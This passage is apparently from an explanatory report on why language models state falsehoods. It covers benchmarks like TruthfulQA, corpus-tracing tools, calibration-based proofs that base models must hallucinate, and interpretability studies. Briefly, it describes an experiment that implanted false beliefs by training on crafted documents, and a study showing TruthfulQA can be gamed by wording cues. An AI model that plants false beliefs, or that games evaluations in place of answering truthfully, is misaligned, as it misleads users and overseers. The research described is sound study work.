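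The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access managed 94%. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

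Imitation would explain this pattern. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more of the superstitions in the text. Lin and colleagues tested whether the questions had instead confused large models for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. When they paraphrased the original questions, the scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that many of the false answers were imitations, but the researchers did not search the training text, so they couldn't confirm it for any particular answer.

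Newer models do much better on such questions. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), models choose between one true and one false answer. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, though the human score comes from the version with written answers. More capable models now tend to score higher, apparently even among base models. Post-training also helps a lot, since base models score well below chat models with similar results on general tests.

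Part of the improvement may come from flaws in the test. Bang and colleagues call TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they also found wrong answers in its key. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The version with two answers has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length and the number of negations. Without the questions, it labeled answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful feature, presumably because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

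None of this shows that leading models rely on such cues, and Evans and colleagues found that models' scores on the old and new versions were very highly correlated. Current models probably repeat fewer famous misconceptions, but that doesn't mean they invent fewer falsehoods. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both made up meanings for PGGB.

### Searching the training text

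The direct way to find out whether a model repeated a claim is to search its training data. This is possible for OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all the text the model trained on. For the largest of the three models the tool covers, that text consists of 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training examples.

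Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers sort it in advance. They treat each position in the corpus as the start of an entry that runs on from there, and put the entries in dictionary order. This places all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and finding them among the 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, the entries on either side of where it would be show the longest opening part of it that the corpus does contain.

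OLMoTrace searches from every position in the answer for the longest stretches that appear word for word in the corpus. It then keeps those least likely to occur by chance, based on how common their tokens are. For a 450-token answer, it keeps 23 stretches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

In one example, OLMo states that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlights the words and shows pages that contain them, so a user can check where the claim appears and whether those pages are reliable. If the claim were a common misconception, the same search would show pages that repeat it.

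Fabrications are harder to recognize this way. If OLMo gave Kalai's birthday as 15 June, the tool might well highlight "was born on 15 June", because many biographies of other people contain those words. The training data might still contain no such claim about Kalai. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document is not evidence that a statement is true, or proof that the document caused the model to make it.

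### Sorting errors by what the corpus contained

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) investigated where hallucinations come from in *HALoGEN*. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, using 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. Programs split each response into small parts and checked them against a source chosen for the task, such as the official index of Python packages for code. The researchers then searched training text for samples of the errors from some of the tasks.

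"HALoGEN: Fantastic LLM Hallucinations and Where to Find Them" sorts errors into three types. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training corpus. In a Type B error, the corpus contained the false claim, or contained something that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim. An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, if a model says that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, its corpus might include both news reports that he was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say Kenya.

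| | False claim in the corpus | False claim not in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct fact in the corpus** | Types A and B together | Type A alone |
| **Correct fact not in the corpus** | Type B alone | Type C |

Ravichander and colleagues use the word "fabrication" only for Type C errors. In a Type A error, the model had access to the right answer but gave a wrong one. If that wrong answer was not in the corpus, the model invented it, so the error is also a fabrication under the definition used here.

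The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Errors examined | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | 25 to 73 nonexistent package names from each of eight models | 38% to 72% of the names were in the corpus searched |
| Where US senators studied | answers to 500 questions, from six models | the correct college was commonly in the corpus |
| Meetings between historical figures | 100 from each of three models | the two names were rarely in the same document |
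| News summaries | 100 statements | 83% misrepresented the article and 17% added something from outside it |
| Simplified texts | 49 samples with terms to search for | 65% of the terms were in the corpus |

Across all eight models, 176 of the 367 package names (48%) were in the corpus searched. The text that contained them was often not false, though, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence of imitation. Some names belonged to private files in a programmer's own project, and others came from programs in a different language or were outdated. An `import` line that worked on its author's computer is not a false claim that anyone can download the package. The models used these names in the wrong context, so the share of false claims they copied must be lower than 48%.

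Some of the names were correct in the code. The researchers explain that the official index lists some packages under a different name from the one programmers type. For example, `rest_framework`, one of the supposedly nonexistent packages, is what programmers import after installing `djangorestframework`.

For the questions about senators, the researchers asked whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, using only combinations for which the answer was no. Models that answered yes had to name a senator, and so falsely claimed that the senator had attended that college. The senator's actual college was commonly in the corpus, so missing information can't explain many of these errors.

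The clearest cases of invention came from questions about meetings between people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The researchers counted an error as Type B if both names appeared anywhere in one document, even if the document didn't mention a meeting. Few errors met even this loose standard, so the models had probably not read about the meetings anywhere. Models differed widely in how often they accepted the false premise. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, accepted it for 87% of the pairs, while GPT-4 accepted it for almost none.

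For the summaries, the prompt contained the relevant information, and *HALoGEN* counts any statement it doesn't support as a hallucination, even a true one. The 17% that came from outside the article might have come from training text. Of those 17 statements, 11 were from OLMo, so the researchers examined 50 more of OLMo's errors and found that 46% added outside information. For each addition they could trace, they read ten relevant documents from the corpus and found no support for it.

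### What a search can miss

OLMo was the only one of the eight models in the package test whose developer had disclosed the training data. Its figure, 38%, is the most reliable because Ravichander and colleagues searched the corpus it was trained on. For the other models, they searched public collections of web text, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A name missing from OpenWebText may still be in the corpus that OpenAI used.

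Leading companies don't publish the text they train their models on, so outsiders can seldom be certain that a model invented a false claim rather than repeating it from that text. For the same reason, they can seldom be certain whether the correct fact was in the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* points out that even for widely used sets of questions, researchers have generally not established that all the answers are in a model's pretraining data.

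Even in the right corpus, a search for exact words can miss a claim that appears in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that OLMo's training data contains reworded versions of many test questions, and that the standard methods for removing test questions from training data miss them. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also accepts similar words, and lists 36 matches with test questions that only this kind of search flagged. Human checkers confirmed that many of these were rewordings.

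Computer code has the same problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed its variables. Each new name breaks up the matching text, leaving short fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the true source often no longer ranked first.

A corpus can also imply a claim without stating it. If a page gives the wrong year of birth for a person, a model that calculates their age from it will produce a wrong number that may appear nowhere in the corpus. Calling that number a fabrication would be misleading, because the error came from the page. It seems reasonable to count a claim as present if a reader could infer it directly from a single passage. Counting claims that can only be inferred by combining passages would make the category useless,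 because a large corpus contradicts itself and almost any falsehood could be inferred from it.

A model may be unable to make an inference that a reader could make from the same passage. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which models that learn a fact in one direction fail to answer reliably in the other. For example, a model might learn from a page who someone's mother is, but fail to name the child when asked about the mother. A wrong name would be a Type A error because the corpus implies the answer, even though the model never saw the fact in the form it needed.

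A search can also find a false statement that nobody meant as fact. Quote Investigator's article on the definition of insanity contains both the saying and Einstein's name, but denies that he said it. The paper that reported DeepSeek's wrong dates for Kalai's birthday lists all three, so a newer corpus may well contain "15-06" near Kalai's name. Someone has to read the matching pages to see whether they make the claim, reject it or include it in a story.

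Whether a false sentence is a fabrication or an imitated falsehood depends on which model produces it. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that inventions in such text pass from the "teacher" model to the "student", and describes basing the text on Wikipedia passages to prevent this. The same false sentence would be a fabrication when the teacher writes it and an imitated falsehood when the student repeats it.

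### Facts that researchers made up

*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that how often a particular fact appears in a corpus is hard to estimate, even when the corpus is complete. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up facts that no model could have been trained on. The paper uses examples such as "Hoibalbali", the cure for a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". A model can learn such a fact only if the researchers include it in the training text.

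The simplest version of this idea requires no training. Bang and colleagues asked models about things that don't exist. They made 8,000 names by mixing parts of the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against databases of real ones. They also had language models invent 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and used a web search to confirm that nothing had those names. They then counted how often each model answered as if the thing were real:

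| Model | Mixed names | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

One Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico. No such plant exists, so no page about it could have misled the model. Rates of invention varied between models, and Llama 3.1 405B usually didn't invent an answer, so a model doesn't have to invent one when it has no information. These models are from 2024, and their rates are weak evidence about current models.

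Researchers can also plant a falsehood in the training data. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), they trained models on documents that stated a chosen false fact, such as bad advice about baking cakes, and the models' answers came to agree with it. Training on invented conversations also worked, as long as the models learned from both sides. Unlike a corpus search, such an experiment can show that false text causes a model to repeat a falsehood.

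Training a model from scratch on invented facts alone gives the most complete control. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program drew each person's date of birth at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which gives 67,200 possible dates. It chose most other details, such as the university, from about 100 to 1,000 options each, and wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates. A model that has never seen a person's date of birth has one chance in 67,200 of guessing it, so lucky guesses hardly affect the results.

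In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted these biographies to study when models begin to hallucinate. Each invented person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The main model had eight layers and 44 million weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The researchers tested it on sentences it had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a biography word for word.

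The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each university, city and employer was overall. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that was longer when the data included more people. It began to learn which details belonged to which person only after this plateau.

The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in its training data. For these people, a well-calibrated model would use the overall frequencies. If there were 100 equally common universities, for example, it would give each one a probability of 1%, for a penalty of about 4.6. If it instead gave 90% to one wrong university and divided the rest equally among the others, the penalty would be about 6.9. A penalty higher than the one from using overall frequencies is therefore a sign of misplaced confidence.

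Zucchet and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence, which appeared when the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. The model was less confident about people it had not seen, but it still favored particular wrong answers. It could not have copied those answers from a mistake in the data, because the training text contained no false statements about anyone. However, the model had no way to abstain, since every biography it trained on filled in every detail. A much larger model trained on ordinary text might behave differently.

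## Why error-free training data still yields false statements

Zucchet and colleagues' small model gave wrong answers after training on error-free text, but one model can't show whether every language model would do the same. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a base model must state falsehoods at a predictable rate, regardless of its network design or how clean its training data is.

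A language model can produce false statements from error-free data because it uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it. For example, people post that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. To predict new posts well, a model has to give some probability to many combinations of person, food, place and day that it has never seen. When it writes a post, it draws from these combinations, almost all of which describe lunches that never happened.

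Kalai and colleagues mention two models that never produce falsehoods. One always answers "I don't know", and the other recites a random document from an error-free corpus. Both are bad at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the source of the text would also make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large corpus to learn them. One therefore has to prove that a model makes errors if it predicts well after training on a limited corpus.

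### Generating true statements and recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid statements, including abstentions, and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The training corpus is a sample from a source that produces each statement $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and never produces an error, so $p(\mathcal{E})=0$. The trained model produces $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate is the probability that it produces an error, $\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

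They compare writing with a yes-or-no test that asks of each statement, "Is it valid?" Half of the test statements come from the source and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test with the help of a simple rule, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each one exactly that much. The share of test statements that the rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

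$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the source gives to the same statements.

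Suppose the source consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The corpus covers 800 of the people, and the model has learned their birthdays perfectly. It has no information about the other 200, so it spreads their share of the probability evenly over the year. Each possible birthday statement about them gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects all 200 true ones. Those 200 statements make up a tenth of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.1.

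The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of about 0.197. The actual rate is 0.199, because a fifth of the model's statements are about these 200 people and 364 in 365 of those are wrong. Two other models might have learned the same 800 birthdays but treat the remaining people differently:

| What the model does for the other 200 people | $\delta$ | Minimum from the theorem | Actual error rate |
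|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all dates | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| Always gives the same wrong date for each person | 0.2 | none | 0.200 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0.2 | none | 0 |

A model can avoid errors here only if $\delta$ is large, but a large $\delta$ doesn't guarantee that it will.

The proof considers statements above and below the threshold separately. The test misclassifies every false statement above the threshold, and each one adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the misclassification rate. The model generates each of these statements with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each adds more than twice as much to the error rate.

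Below the threshold, the mistakes in the test are the true statements that the rule rejects. Half the test comes from the source, so these statements' share of the source is twice their contribution to the misclassification rate. The share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is at least that share of the source minus $\delta$. True statements below the threshold make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's total output, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false. Adding the bounds for the two sides of the threshold gives the theorem.

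The theorem is useful because researchers already know a lot about what makes classification hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn to reject "Greatings", and language models rarely write it. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a classifier can't learn to reject a false date for someone it has no information about.

Kalai and colleagues argue that, apart from limits on computation, the errors come from fitting the model to the text, whatever order it writes in. A model that writes one token at a time does have to continue with something once it has written "Adam Kalai was born on", but any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be expressed as probabilities for the next token.

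### What calibration means in the proof

The theorem gives a useful lower bound only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 80% of the source but 90% of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down to a total of 80%, and the others up to 20%, would reduce the average training penalty by about 0.044. In general, $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the penalty as one scales the probabilities of statements above the threshold up or down. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment would reduce the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum.

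This is a weak condition. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would satisfy it without having learned anything. Kalai and Vempala use a stricter measure in their earlier proof. They group together all the pieces of information to which the model gives the same probability, and require the average probability in the source to match it within each group. If $g(y)$ is the model's probability for a piece of information $y$, and $B$ is one such group, the miscalibration is

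$$\text{Mis}(g,p)=\frac12\sum_{B}\sum_{y\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|}-g(y)\right| .$$

In the example, the model that spreads its probability evenly gives 1/365,000 to each of 73,000 statements about the 200 unknown people. Together these statements make up a fifth of the source, so their average probability there is 0.2 divided by 73,000, which is also 1/365,000. Because the two match, the model is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though nearly everything it writes about those people is false.

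Calibration in this sense measures how closely a model matches the source text, not how often it is right when it is 70% confident. A model that answers "I don't know" about the 200 people is miscalibrated in the table because that answer never appears in the source text, yet its confidence may be entirely accurate. Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model without hallucinations must be poorly calibrated therefore doesn't mean that it must misjudge what it knows.

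The evidence that real base models have a small $\delta$ is indirect. Both papers cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala point out that this differs from calibration in free writing. The argument from the training penalty is also incomplete. It concerns the average penalty over the whole source, but training reduces the penalty on a finite corpus, and a model can do that partly by memorizing. Zucchet and colleagues' model favored particular wrong answers for unseen people, so it was probably not well calibrated by this measure.

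### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a real corpus, but we can estimate how often the source states one of them. This frequency is called the *missing mass*. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, called *singletons*, divided by the total number of examples. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

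This works because a new example from the source has almost the same relationship to a corpus of $N$ examples as an example removed at random has to the remaining $N-1$. The removed example's fact is missing from the rest exactly when it was a singleton, so the probability of this is the number of singletons divided by $N$. The probability that a new example states a fact missing from the corpus is therefore about the same.

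The singleton rate is a share of all statements, including repetitions. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements, with 100 about each of eight celebrities and one about each of 200 other people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 0.20, even though 200 of the 208 people appear only once. Roughly one in five new statements will be about someone the corpus doesn't mention.

Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the source either gives that answer or abstains. For questions missing from the corpus, a model can only guess or abstain. If it is calibrated, it answers about as often as the source does, and nearly all of those answers are wrong. With a probability of at least 99%,

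$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{w}-s_N , \qquad s_N=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, leaving out abstentions, and $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The term $s_N$ allows for chance variation in the sample.

There are 364 wrong answers to a question about a birthday. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the minimum depends heavily on the size of the corpus:

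| Training examples | Subtracted for the two valid responses | Subtracted for chance variation | Minimum error rate, before subtracting $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.19 |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a good approximation when the corpus is very large and $\delta$ is small, but with 100,000 examples the formula gives no minimum.

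The lower figure for a million examples doesn't mean that smaller corpora produce better models. It is lower because the proof has to allow for more chance variation. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is, with the same 99% probability, at most

$$\text{sr}\left(1-\frac{1}{W+1}\right)+\frac{13}{\sqrt N},$$

where $W$ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, this maximum is about 0.20 for a billion examples and 0.21 for a million. For a billion examples, the minimum and maximum nearly meet, so nobody could raise the minimum much by finding a better proof.

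These rates assume that people ask about each person as often as the source mentions them, so most questions are about celebrities. If a user asked only about people missing from the corpus, such a model would give a wrong date 364 times out of 365, unless it abstained. By contrast, a large corpus mentions nearly all capital cities many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula gives no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

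Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the people who wrote the text. Those people abstained when they didn't know something themselves, and that is a poor guide to which facts are missing from the model's corpus.

### Tests with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year, taken from IMDb. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate another 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about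 50%.

If the small terms are ignored, a 50% error rate at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the theory only if miscalibration is at least 0.5. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate, but the exact relationship varied between types of model and data. They therefore used the formula as a guide and did not try to confirm its numbers.

They then trained four small neural networks on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The networks hallucinated less when fewer facts were singletons. Kalai and Vempala, who had proposed the theory, reviewed the study for the journal that published it. Kalai and colleagues write that it "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. The study does support the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence for the exact minimum hallucination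 rate.

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making the model less calibrated might reduce hallucinations. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times at the end of training. In T5-Small, one of the four networks, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas normal training would have continued to improve it slowly.

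Unlike T5, the two GPT-2 networks hallucinated more when the repetition came at the end, and 8–10% less when it came at the beginning. GPT-2 is more like current chatbots than T5 is, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide. Part of the improvement may also come from a loss of variety, since a model that keeps generating the repeated biographies invents fewer new ones. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition could bias a model toward the repeated facts.

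### Output that goes beyond the corpus

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinations just by giving up calibration. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the total probability it gives to statements that aren't in its training corpus. If the corpus contains no errors, every false statement is an innovation. They prove that nearly all innovation is false under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare, and nothing distinguishes unseen true statements from unseen false ones.

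If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones because there are many more of them. If it concentrates on a few, it has no way of choosing the true ones. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's output from outside the corpus is false. A model that always gives the same wrong date for an unknown person is miscalibrated, but it still hallucinates because it produces a false statement that is not in the corpus.

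More training data reduces hallucination only if it makes the model go beyond its corpus less often. Das and Srivastava suggest treating a search tool as another addition to the corpus. A model with a search tool can still hallucinate whenever it goes beyond both its corpus and the pages it found.

It is hard to decide what counts as new. A chatbot constantly writes sentences that are not in its training data, and many of them are true because they reword familiar facts. Das and Srivastava therefore also tried counting a sentence as new only if a program found no training sentence with a very similar meaning.

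Das and Srivastava tested both measures on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, people and language models judged hallucination by deciding whether each text could be a review, which mainly shows whether the text made sense, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is still unclear whether the two rates are related in this way in modern language models.

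### How far the assumptions hold

Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with *systematic* ones, which a model can work out from rules. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Their minimum hallucination rate doesn't apply to systematic facts. Many other facts are only partly arbitrary. If someone eats the same lunch in the same café every day, their lunch on a given day is predictable, and a model can make a reasonable guess about where a computer scientist studied. ChatGPT may have guessed the right university for Kalai's doctorate this way, or it may have recalled it.

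The 2024 proof allows for some predictability, but its guarantee weakens as the most likely unseen statement becomes more probable relative to the average unseen statement. Treating facts as random is therefore a good approximation for birthdays but a poor one for details that follow from a person's profession or nationality.

The proof also depends on what counts as a fact. In the 2024 version, a fact is any statement that the source could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava point out that this definition ignores whether a statement is true. If the source is Wikipedia, any false statement in it counts as a fact, while lucky guesses and other accurate additions count as hallucinations because they don't appear there.

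Kalai and Vempala chose this definition for simplicity, and say that their results would be the same if the set of facts were defined separately. The later proof by Kalai and colleagues does define it separately. Its set $\mathcal{V}$ can contain true statements that are not in the source, so a guess that happens to be true counts as valid. The proof still assumes that the source contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained on a corpus with errors to give more false answers, since it can repeat those errors as well as produce new ones.

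The argument that $\delta$ is small applies only to base models. Post-training can move a model's probabilities away from those of the source, for example by making "I don't know" more likely, and the formula then allows a lower error rate. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues separately argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers grade them.

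### Why models invent references

The theory explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Academics want people to find their work, so a paper's title may appear on the author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears more than once. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few singletons among references, and conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. Yet Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 often did, and Linardon and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o.

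This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means that singletons can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may have too little capacity, because its weights must also encode many other kinds of information. A database built from the same corpus would return the titles exactly, so giving a model access to one could help even if the database contained nothing new.

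Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model rather than a lack of data. Their simplest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", those two words are "out of". The model therefore assigns the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, and if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More examples wouldn't help, because the model can't use the pronoun at the start of the sentence.

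Modern networks can process the whole sentence, so their problem with references must be less extreme. Linardon and colleagues' results suggest that repetition still matters, since GPT-4o invented a much smaller share of its references on major depression than on two less studied disorders. A paper that appears five times in a corpus is not a singleton, but five appearances may still be too few for the network to store its title, authors, year and page numbers reliably. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it counts only facts that appear once.

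### Whether hallucinations are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define formal worlds in which every input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates in such a world if it gives any other output for at least one input. They prove that every model a computer can run will hallucinate in some such world, no matter how much training data it has.

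The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Put all the models in a list, with a separate entry for each stage of a model's training, and put all possible inputs in another list. Then choose the correct output for the first input so that the first model gets it wrong, the correct output for the second input so that the second model gets it wrong, and so on:

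| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 | C | **C** | B |
| Model 3 | B | A | **B** |
| Correct output | anything but A | anything but C | anything but B |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The correct outputs can also be chosen so that each model is wrong infinitely often. For example, the correct output for the tenth input can be one that none of the first ten models gives. If the same rule applies to every input, Model 1 is wrong on every input, Model 2 is wrong on every input from the second onward, and so on.

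The mathematics is sound, but it shows less about chatbots than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues choose the correct outputs specifically to make the models fail, and the proof does not show that models must fail on questions about birthdays or dissertations. Because the proof allows only one correct output per input, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods.

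Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". To show that a system can avoid them, they describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It could give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it would answer "I don't know" to anything it couldn't look up or calculate. This program would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

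Even if base models inevitably make errors, those errors could be rare. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all tokens could in principle write any false sentence. Kalai and Vempala note that this hardly matters if the total probability of false sentences is tiny, so they calculate an error rate.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to Xu and colleagues' proof. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error less than once in a million questions.

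Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every input and output in its corpus and returns an empty reply to anything else. To guarantee success without assumptions about language, the program needs data that grows exponentially with question length. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible ten-character strings, more than the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's corpus. They also prove that no method can avoid such growth without assumptions about language, but stress that real models can use patterns in language.

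The dispute has continued in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues. The second paper gives further proofs that hallucinations are inevitable, but also proposes two "escape routes", one of which involves retrieval.

Suzuki and colleagues' result is compatible with the singleton bound. Their program succeeds once its corpus covers nearly everything that users will ask, and by then the missing mass and the singleton rate are both close to zero. No realistic corpus comes close to that coverage for birthdays that appear in a single obituary or nowhere at all. Kalai and Vempala assume that the corpus is an accurate but incomplete sample of its source, although Suzuki and colleagues set that work aside as a case where the training data and the real world have different distributions.

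## How true material is recombined into a false answer

Singletons help estimate how often a base model will state falsehoods, but they don't explain how a network arrives at a particular falsehood. For example, ChatGPT invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation that was close in subject to the real one. Researchers have investigated such answers by tracing how a network processes a question from layer to layer, and by changing numbers inside the network to see whether the answer changes.

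### From a name to an answer

For each token in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, the token's *state*, which every layer updates. *Attention* copies information from one token's state to another's, and artificial neurons process each state separately. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's state to score each possible next token.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traces how Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, processes prompts about films, songs, cities and basketball players, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". In the early layers, attention combines the parts of the film's name in the state of the name's last token. In later layers, attention copies attributes of the film from that state to the end of the prompt, where they raise the score of the director's name. The researchers located these steps by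 copying states from a run with a familiar name into a run with an unfamiliar one and measuring which copies moved the scores toward those of the first run.

A network can also combine several facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of *features*, patterns of activity that people can often match to a concept. When the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

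Sacramento is a state capital, so the false answer combined true material in the wrong way. The researchers caused this mistake deliberately, but a network could make a similar one on its own if it retrieved something related to the question instead of the right fact.

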